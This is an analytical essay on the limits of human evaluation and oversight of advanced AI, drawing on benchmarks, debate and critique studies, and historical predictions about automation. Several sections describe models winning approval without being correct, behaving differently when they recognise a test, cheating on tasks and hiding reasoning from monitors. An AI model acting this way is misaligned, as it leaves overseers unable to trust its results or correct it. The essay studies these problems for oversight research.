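OpenAI's claim that evaluating work is easier than producing it is clearly true of a sudoku, and of a proof that a computer can check. In 2022, the alignment researcher John Wentworth gave portable air conditioners with a single hose as a counterexample. They blow hot air out of the window but draw warm air into the rest of the house. Buyers feel the cool air in front of them and leave good reviews. People dispute how much cooling is lost, but a buyer who doesn't know about the problem won't look for it.

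*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. Every problem had a definite answer that was hard to guess, and the researchers converted formulas into numbers to avoid needing an AI grader, which might introduce its own errors.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have got several more problems wrong than it really had. When consulted again, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions, and in every one of these cases Astra's answer matched the corrected solution. Its final score was 49 out of 50, at an average cost of less than $3 a problem.

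The experts could still judge weaker models, some of whose errors would have been obvious to an expert. For example, two models used formulas from a paper about five dimensions when the problem required a calculation in four. Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 46 problems, made subtler errors. Human evaluation therefore seems to get less reliable as models improve, which is when the laboratories' plans depend on it most.

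But the test also shows that evaluators can correct their mistakes. The physicists were wrong at first, but they recognised the right answer when a disagreement made them look again. They could do this because each problem had one answer that they could recalculate. If the expert and the model had made the same error, it would have been missed, because no disagreement would have prompted a second look.

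Tests in subjects other than physics also have faulty answer keys. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published evidence contradicted about 29 per cent of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a test specialists wrote to be as hard as possible for AI. OpenAI hired 93 software developers in 2024 to screen a set of programming problems, but in 2026 it found that many of the tests it re-examined rejected correct solutions. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that expert re-grading also exposed broken evaluations in other physics tests.

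Experiments with critique and debate show that some forms of AI assistance help human evaluators. In 2024 OpenAI tested CriticGPT, a model trained to find bugs in code. It caught more of the bugs that researchers had planted than paid contractors reviewing the code did, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. Adding a human reviewer reduced these false alarms, and the pair caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone.

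Salman Rahman and colleagues tested debate in 2025 by asking people to judge disputed claims about COVID-19. Some heard one AI adviser, which might be arguing for the false side, and others heard two advisers argue against each other. Those who heard a debate were about 10 percentage points more accurate than those who heard a single adviser. People who began with mainstream views gained about 15 points and sceptics about 5. The comparison doesn't show that debate was better than letting people look at the evidence for themselves.

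That same year Rishub Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied people checking facts in AI-written text. People relied too much on an AI assistant when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, but were better at judging when to trust it if it showed only search results and evidence. Accuracy also improved when the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest. This fits the earlier finding that people and AI do better when they handle different parts of a task.

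These experiments used questions whose answers the researchers already knew. Laboratories want to use the methods on questions whose answers nobody knows, where they can't directly measure how well the methods work.

### Finding the hours

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, for a total of 880,000 agent-hours. If 100 people had checked the work around the clock during those 88 hours, they would have had one hour for every 100 agent-hours, or one for every 300 if each worked eight hours a day. Agents also read and write much faster than people, so an hour of their work may take a person far longer than an hour to check.

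Nobody had to read all that work, because a computer checked the final proof. Without such a check, evaluators can read a random sample. If they read 1 per cent of the agents' actions and recognise every harmful one they see, the chance that they find at least one of *k* harmful actions is

1 − 0.99^*k*

| Harmful actions in the record | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
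| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

A sample of agents' work can reveal habits, such as exaggerating results, but would probably miss a single serious act, such as an agent deleting a safety test.

Laboratories use AI to search whole collections of transcripts for rare events. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. A first scan of roughly 481 million transcripts picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. At five minutes each, reviewing those would have taken about 380 people a year. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

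An earlier search, which also relied on an AI agent and covered about 141,000 transcripts, had found only three of the four. It had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Using AI made this kind of search possible, but Anthropic noticed the omission only because it was preparing material for outside evaluators at METR.

### When the work steers the judge

The robot hand hovered in front of the camera because training rewarded whatever earned approval, not because it was trying to deceive anyone. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues showed in 2024 that the same thing happens with language models. In their study, people had three to ten minutes to judge each answer. After training on human approval, the models' answers won more approval but were no more likely to be correct. People became about 24 percentage points more likely to accept a wrong answer to a reading question and about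 18 points more likely to accept a faulty program.

More time would have helped those evaluators, but AI is now also more persuasive than debate champions. A judge who can rely only on the arguments can be misled by that skill, and debate protects the judge only if the honest side can use it equally well.

A model can also mislead an evaluator by behaving differently when it recognises a test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, examines models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that monitors, often AI models themselves, read an agent's actions and the reasoning it writes down. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), by AISI researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

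凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, reports that in 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading its thoughts. The article also reports that GPT-6 Astra could solve competition problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing any working, while earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes. An evaluator who reads the written reasoning may therefore see less of what led to the answer. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

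Thinking about a test does not always change what a model does. Anthropic had a judge model score how strongly internal signs of test awareness in Mythos 5.2 were connected to its choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, by this measure, awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36 per cent for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for not saying whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Readers need that information to know how far to adjust the test results.

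OpenAI's paper *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how the company's own models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations in real use, in which agents doing long tasks met warnings, restrictions or obstacles. Surprisingly, all six models behaved less safely in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted its performance substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the opposite direction when it was incorrect.

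*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment on another company's model that seems at first to contradict this. Given a task designed to tempt it to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions began by saying that the task belonged to a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour". The same sentence barely affected the previous version, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 per cent. The result may still fit Hsu and Arnesen's explanation, because the sentence reveals what the test measures as well as that there is a test. The work took a couple of days, and peralice called it very tentative.

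One remedy is to make tests resemble ordinary use. In a method called deployment simulation, OpenAI takes the beginnings of real conversations, has a new model continue them, and grades what it does. The method seems to make models much less likely to notice that they are being tested, and it takes less manual work than writing new scenarios. But it finds only problems that occur fairly often in current use, so evaluators still need artificial tests for rare and serious ones.

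### Whether a verdict takes effect

Developers can overrule human evaluators who turn out to be right. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users. Some of its expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because its formal evaluations and trials with users looked good. It later called this the wrong decision.

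Outside evaluators may not get to test a model before its release. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reported that Anthropic had declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. AISI did test the next version early, but the earlier refusal showed that Anthropic could decide whether to give it access.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives one example of how much an outside evaluator can do at present. For six weeks starting in early December 2026, staff of Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will examine OpenAI's alignment tests at OpenAI's offices. They will see models' raw reasoning, safety documents, and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI is not paying them, and Transluce controls what its report concludes.

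But OpenAI has kept considerable control. It approves the staff and decides whether to grant further access. It can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from the report, which may not include results about internal-only models. Transluce will disclose any access that OpenAI refuses, and it says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The terms include no power to delay or block a model. However, an unredacted version of the report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI has given that committee authority to delay releases, so a warning from Transluce could lead to a delay.

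### The case for handing evaluation to AI in steps

Some researchers conclude that people should gradually hand evaluation over to AI. In a 2025 essay, Josh Clymer, an AI safety researcher, proposed that developers begin with AI agents about as capable as human experts, when people can still test them thoroughly. If the agents proved at least as trustworthy as the people they would replace, they could take over safety work, including evaluating their successors. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, argued that year that AI should first take over research that can be checked by experiment, and later take over conceptual arguments about how a future system might behave, because those are harder to evaluate.

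The figures on hours and the corrected physics solutions both support this view. An AI evaluator also doesn't lose concentration, and developers can test it on thousands of planted errors, a test that would exhaust a person.

AI evaluators catch fewer errors if they make the same mistakes as the systems they evaluate. Two reviewers who each miss 10 per cent of errors will together miss only 1 per cent if their mistakes are independent, but 10 per cent if they miss the same ones. Shashwat Goel and colleagues found in 2025 that AI judges favoured models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved.

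Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated in 2025 how well a chain of overseers might work, with each model supervising a somewhat stronger one. They measured how models performed in four games and calculated the best number of steps. The first overseer and the final system were 400 rating points apart, a gap at which the stronger player in chess would be expected to score about 91 per cent. They estimated that oversight would succeed about 52 per cent of the time in debates, but only 10 per cent of the time when the overseer had to find a hidden flaw in code. These estimates don't support the hope that small steps are enough to make oversight safe, though games between older models may be a poor guide to a carefully built system.

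### The case for outside evaluators who can block

Others want people from outside the companies to have the final say. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it believed AI could not be built safely. As long as that promise is voluntary, the company decides when the condition has been met. The legislation he outlined in November would also give the government power to block risky training.

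This argument sets a moral limit, which is that someone answerable to the people who would bear the risk should decide how much risk is acceptable. Many of those people do not own shares in the company or work there. The argument applies whether or not people are the better judges.

Evaluators with power can achieve little without information, though. American regulators could have refused to certify Boeing's 737 MAX, but Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had misled the regulators about a flight-control system involved in two crashes, which killed 346 people. Outside evaluators of AI would need full access to the models and their own AI tools to get through the material.

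Human evaluators would also make mistakes. The physicists would have rejected several correct results from GPT-6 Astra if their first verdicts had been final. But a veto can be worth having even if it is usually wrong. Suppose that releasing a dangerous system does a hundred times as much harm as delaying a safe one. If evaluators block 50 systems and only one is dangerous, they prevent as much harm as 100 delays would cause, and they delay 49 safe systems.

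The factor of a hundred is invented, and the true figure is part of the dispute. Amodei opposes a general pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because he expects AI to bring great benefits, especially in medicine. He thinks a long delay could do serious harm.

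## What the cases share, and whether the pattern extends to oversight of AI

A laboratory that relies on people to evaluate its AI is in effect predicting that they will stay good enough at the task for as long as it matters. People have made similar predictions about chess, driving, music and medicine. The table scores fourteen of them, followed by the prediction about evaluation. "Cannot" marks a claim that machines lack some ability, and the forecaster's qualifications are in brackets.

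| Claim | Reason | Machines now | Use and jobs | People still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smyslov, 1963: the best people will outplay machines at chess | Cannot: imagination | Far stronger than any person | Players train with engines; professional chess continues | Play one another |
| Hofstadter, 1979: a program must live and feel to write music like Chopin's | Cannot: feeling | Passed for Chopin with a music faculty, in a short piece | A third of uploads to Deezer, 0.5% of streams | Perform live |
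| Autor and colleagues, 2003: driving (at present) | Cannot: no written rules | Crash less than people in mapped cities | Driverless taxis in 15 US cities; more truck drivers | Drive almost everywhere else |
| Autor and colleagues, 2003: diagnosis (yet) | Cannot: no written rules | Beat most doctors on written cases | Doctors use AI as an aid; more radiologists | Examine patients, decide |
| Kasparov, 2005: a person with an engine will beat an engine | Cannot: judging which engine to trust | Match the old teams alone | Nearly all top correspondence games end in draws | Choose openings |
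| Frey and Osborne, 2013: persuasion (a decade or two) | Cannot: social intelligence | Out-persuade champion debaters | US telemarketing jobs halved in five years | Look after long-standing clients |
| Frey and Osborne, 2013: handling irregular objects (a decade or two) | Cannot: dexterity | Slow outside tidy places | Few robots; more home care aides | Do nearly all of it |
| Topol Review, 2019: empathy | Cannot: compassion | Write replies that readers rate higher | Millions confide in chatbots | Share feelings, give physical care |
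| Karpathy, 2025: AI generates, people verify | Cannot: reliability | Check formal proofs fully, code in part | About half of developers always check AI's code | Decide what to release |
| Buzzard, 2026: knowing what to ask (might) | Cannot: taste | Choose good experiments once someone defines success | Agents run experiments; people set the direction | Choose the questions |
| Simon, 1960: work on rough ground, face-to-face services | Cost | Do some of both | Service jobs have grown | Do most of both |
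| Bainbridge, 1983: involvement in automated systems | Cost, public acceptance | Run plants and aircraft in normal conditions | Operators remain, though some taxis have no driver | Take over in emergencies |
| Lee, 2018: teaching and nursing | Preference | Comfort and advise in writing | Care jobs have grown | Wash, lift, look after children |
| Frey and Osborne, 2023: work within long relationships | Preference, trust | Negotiate small contracts | Large clients keep human managers | Deal with those clients |
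| OpenAI, 2022: reviewing AI's alignment research | Checking is easier than producing | Grade answers, search transcripts | Laboratories use AI and human graders | Design tests, decide on releases |

Seven of the ten claims that machines lacked an ability have failed, at least in the form someone could test. The claim about irregular objects has held. The other two, about verifying AI's work and knowing what to ask, cannot be scored yet because they are too recent and the evidence is too mixed.

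None of the four claims about cost or preference has failed outright. Simon's and Bainbridge's have largely held for decades, and Frey and Osborne's for only three years. Lee's has held for physical care but not for comfort and advice. These claims were also tested less severely, because nobody has yet had the choice between a nurse and a robot that could wash them equally well. A claim about preference may therefore appear to succeed only because of a limit on what machines can do. The count excludes Weizenbaum's objection to computer judges and therapists because he was arguing about what people ought to do, which can't be refuted by what machines are able to do.

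### How the claims differ

Smyslov's claim lasted 34 years before the first good evidence against it, the claim about diagnosis 21, the one about driving 17, Hofstadter's 16, the one about persuasion 13, Kasparov's 8 and the one about empathy 4. Newer claims seem to fail faster partly because those that will last longer have not failed yet. A claim from 2019 that has already failed, for example, can have lasted at most seven years.

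Machines did best at tasks whose results were easy to score, such as winning a chess game or raising money as a canvasser. Music and sympathy have no correct answer, but predictions that they would stay human also failed, because listeners could judge a mazurka, and readers a single reply, within minutes. Nobody has run a comparable test on a long novel or a ten-year friendship.

Evaluating AI is more like the novel or the friendship. It may take years to learn whether a verdict of "safe" was right, and by then millions of people may be using the system. Quick votes are a poor substitute, since training on them has already taught models to win approval without being right more often.

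The prediction that manual work would stay human has held up best. Driving is physical too, but engineers made it easier to automate by mapping the streets first. Evaluating AI is almost entirely reading and thinking, so it lacks the protection that manual work has had.

Liability has kept people in some tasks after machines matched their performance. A lawyer still signs the brief, and American public insurers pay for a scan only if a doctor does the final reading. This reason for keeping a person in the task ends when somebody else accepts the liability, as the maker of the eye-screening software IDx-DR did. A similar transfer would be harder for the most powerful AI, because no company could compensate the victims of a large enough disaster.

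Programmers have roughly followed the path people often expect, from doing a task to choosing what the machine does, and then to checking its results. In other cases, people gave up checking but kept other tasks. Waymo removed the safety drivers who watched the road and kept remote assistants who respond to the cars' requests for help. Mathematicians let software check formal proofs while they still chose the problems.

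Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects people to keep doing evaluation. In a conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he compared AI research to a rowing boat that gets an engine. Rowers used to steer as they rowed, but a modern ship may have dozens of specialists who decide where it goes and how. He called evaluation "very resistant to automation" because AI is much better at tasks whose results it can verify. He and Sayash Kapoor had already predicted, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, that controlling AI would make up a growing share of people's work.

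Narayanan's "evaluation" includes working out what the field should want from AI, which is closer to choosing goals than to checking work. AI already does a good deal of the checking, such as grading answers and searching transcripts for bad behaviour. His prediction may be right about setting goals but wrong about much of the checking that alignment plans assign to people.

### The argument from past failures

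Most claims that machines cannot do a task have turned out to be wrong. The claim that people will be needed to evaluate AI is of the same kind, so it will probably be wrong too.

Several writers have made similar arguments, mostly using chess as their example. Ross King, who built a robot that formed and tested its own hypotheses about yeast, points out in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) that a person's contribution in chess may become "neutral or harmful" as the machine improves, and he expects the same in science. He therefore wants human oversight to vary with a system's proven performance and the damage a mistake could do, instead of requiring approval for every action.

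*The last era of human mistakes* extends the comparison to high-stakes decisions in general. If something important depended on a game of chess, it would be irresponsible not to consult a computer, though we might keep some good players to catch its errors, as airlines keep pilots. *Nothing to Check* quotes Dario Amodei as saying that software is already in its "centaur phase", when a person and a machine together beat either alone, and that the phase "may be very brief".

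Chess is only one case. To estimate a chance from a short record, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule that starts by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely. After *n* cases with *f* failures, the chance that the next claim fails is

(*f* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

With seven failures among the eight settled claims, Laplace's rule of succession gives an 80 per cent chance (8/10) that the next such claim will fail. That chance rises to 83 per cent if both unsettled claims fail and falls to 67 per cent if both hold.

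But the rule assumes the claims are independent, and these are related. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1965 that much of human intelligence was beyond digital computers. Muehlhauser found his criticisms of the AI of that time largely correct, but noted that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with the methods of the day. Claims based on the same methods can all fail together when the methods change. The claims about driving, diagnosis, persuasion and empathy all failed once machines could learn these tasks from data. If those four count as one failure and the two about chess as another, the record becomes three failures in four cases, and the rule gives 67 per cent.

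The claims are also a selected group, since people remember the ones that failed strikingly. Adding six forgotten claims that held would lower the share that failed from 80 per cent to 50. AI researchers' choice of tests may add to the bias. In *Position*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues argue that the field concentrates on how well AI performs alone, with the implicit goal of replacing people, when it should measure people and AI working together. A task that people and AI do best together is less likely to become a famous contest.

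The choice of comparison matters even more. If the claim about evaluating AI belongs with the four about cost and preference, the rule gives 17 per cent, or 33 per cent if Lee's claim counts as a failure. The past failures are direct evidence that AI may come to judge AI's work better than people do. They are weaker evidence about whether people can judge that work well enough to keep it safe, because that also depends on people's abilities, and they are no evidence about who should have the final say.

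The argument also includes no date. OpenAI's original plan relied on people for most of the evaluating only until AI could take over. The plan would have worked if people became unnecessary after there was good reason to trust AI evaluators. The danger is that people could lose the ability to judge AI's work before then.

### Is checking easier than producing?

The usual reply is that people can judge work they could not do themselves. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) say it is widely accepted that verification is easier than generation. They suggest that criticising a critique may be easier still, which would let people judge very difficult work by assessing critiques of it, or critiques of those critiques.

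The observation that work is easier to check than to do has exceptions, even in computer science. Writing a program that stops is easy, but no general method can tell whether any given program will stop. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) gives a more ordinary example from policing. When AI produces a score for one well-defined task, a person can judge it against the system's known accuracy. When AI summarises a mass of documents, an analyst can verify the summary only by repeating the analysis that the software was supposed to save them from doing.

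*Metis AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about tasks that depend on judgment and relationships. It advises that a person do these tasks with analytical support from AI, instead of reviewing the AI's finished recommendation. Alignment researchers could work this way too and would get more practice at judging, but they would give up much of the speed that makes automated research attractive.

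The shift to AI systems that find their own rules refuted many of the old claims, but it also makes checking harder. Susskind notes that the AI systems of the 1980s could explain their decisions fairly easily, because they followed rules that reflected human ones. The newer systems are more opaque.

A fixed speed advantage in checking also stops being enough as output grows. If checking takes a tenth as long as producing, 100 people can keep up with 1,000 researchers who work at human speed, but not with 10,000.

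### What people add when AI is better on average

People can improve an AI's judgments even if they are worse judges than the AI, as long as they make different mistakes. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) measured this in fact-checking experiments on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini.

The AI was right 87.7 per cent of the time and individual people 75.1 per cent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was not confident, the majority vote of several people was right 71.3 per cent of the time and the AI 60.5 per cent. Leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent, or 91.3 per cent when they could see the AI's evidence but not its verdict. With that evidence, people removed about three in ten of the AI's errors while judging only 15 per cent of the sentences.

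So people can be less accurate than a machine overall and still be useful. But the method depends on the AI's confidence tracking its accuracy, and a deceptive AI could overstate its confidence. The researchers also chose the cut-off for "confident" using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which may exaggerate that gain. The best arrangement also changed. In a later round, when the people had more practice, the AI's evidence no longer helped them, and seeing its verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

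Jain and colleagues still expect people to remain necessary, partly because AI raters might scheme to sabotage the process. That reason holds even if the AI is a much better judge than people, since a scheming system could use its skill against those relying on it. A group that left Google DeepMind to pursue research on human-AI complementarity has $11 million in grant money for the work. The group predicts in *Sampura Research Human AI Complementarity for Alignment* that people will have complementary strengths "for many years to come", but acknowledges that many in the field expect the human role to shrink.

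### Who should have the final say

How well a machine performs does not determine who should be in charge of it. Similarly, a patient has the right to refuse an operation that every doctor recommends, even though the doctors know more about medicine.

Jain and colleagues made a related argument that people are by definition the source of information about human values. Charlie, a commenter on the Alignment Forum version of *Human-AI Complementarity*, agreed but denied that people must therefore stay involved. He argued that a committee reviewing an AI's proposals is a physical system, so a good enough AI could predict its verdict and use the prediction as feedback. If the prediction were accurate, the committee would not need to meet. He added that real committees are easier to manipulate.

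The prediction might be useful, but someone would have to check it against real meetings, especially on new questions, where people may not know what they think until they have talked. It would also lack authority. An opinion poll that perfectly predicted an election would not make the winner president, because voters have the right to decide.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* divides the roles between AI systems, which would manage the risks of powerful AI, and people, who would keep control of long-run decisions that depend on values, such as how to govern the Earth. People could then hand over tasks that AI does better without giving up the right to decide. But the line between the roles is hard to draw, because managing risk involves deciding how much risk to accept, which also depends on values.

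People also need some understanding to use their authority. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) warns that overseers of AI may lose that understanding through lack of practice, as Bainbridge's plant operators did. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that, because developers train models on human feedback, careless approvals today may teach the next model to behave in ways that people approve carelessly. The paper recommends deliberate pauses, rotation of overseers, and practice to preserve their skills.

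### Whether law and morality can reserve the role

A law can keep people in a role regardless of what machines can do. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) describes a defence project in which national law required human responsibility for lethal decisions. The interviewee said that the law, not the technology, kept a person in control, but expected the law to change rapidly in an active conflict. That is one person's expectation, but national AI laws have a general weakness in that they do not bind rival countries. The rule on reading scans survives partly because it applies to every American hospital.

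Gwern made the competitive argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argued that advisory AI will be less intelligent and less useful than AI that acts, so a world that limits itself to advisory AI is "highly unstable". An international agreement could remove some of the competitive pressure to let AI act, if countries could verify that others were complying.

Susskind thinks that the economic, preference and moral limits on automation can each erode. People may prefer a human doctor, but they would probably choose a machine if it were sufficiently better. Some people object to machines on moral grounds because they think humans make better decisions, and the machine's results will outweigh that objection once the technology is good enough. Better machines cannot refute the view that a human should decide whatever the results, but Susskind expects even people who hold it to be tempted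 by much better outcomes.

Susskind counts alignment among the moral tasks and notes that most writers on it assume humans should do this work. Their usual reason is safety. That reason depends on results, so by his argument it should weaken over time. If AI overseers prevented more disasters than human overseers, someone who cared only about safety would have to prefer the AI.

The safety argument for human oversight of AI could erode slowly, because someone has to show that AI overseers are safer. Even Waymo's cars have not driven far enough to give a reliable death rate, and no laboratory can compile a comparable record of avoided catastrophes. Until there is better evidence, safety remains a reason to keep people involved, even for someone willing to hand over the role to a safer AI.

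Narayanan gives a reason for keeping people in control that does not depend on results. In his keynote, he called a future in which AI owns and runs companies "already dystopian", whether or not the AI is aligned, because of what it would do to human dignity and democratic government. If he is right, even a perfect safety record would not justify handing over control, but having the right to decide would not make people any better at deciding.

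### Forecasts of replacement have failed too

Anyone who distrusts claims that people will keep a task should also distrust claims that they are about to lose it. In 1959 the mathematician I.J. Good predicted a machine that could design better machines, after which "it will no longer be necessary for people to work". According to Muehlhauser, Good guessed in 1962 that this would happen in 1978, and by 1970 had moved a similar forecast to 1994, give or take ten years. Hinton's advice about radiologists was a later example of a claim that people would soon lose a task.

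Narayanan offers an explanation for such misses. He and his colleagues found that the accuracy of AI agents rose steeply over about two years, while their reliability, including whether they gave the same result each time, improved by only five or ten percentage points. He also notes that factories took 40 years to reorganise around electricity. Laboratories may therefore keep human evaluators long after AI can do the work in a test.

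But most of the failed replacement forecasts were wrong about jobs or dates, and some, like Hinton's, were more accurate about what machines could do. Like radiologists, evaluators could keep their jobs as machines improve, but they might be approving work they no longer understand. In radiology, the later course of a disease can expose a bad reading, but an evaluator who wrongly approves an AI system may learn of the mistake only when the system does harm.
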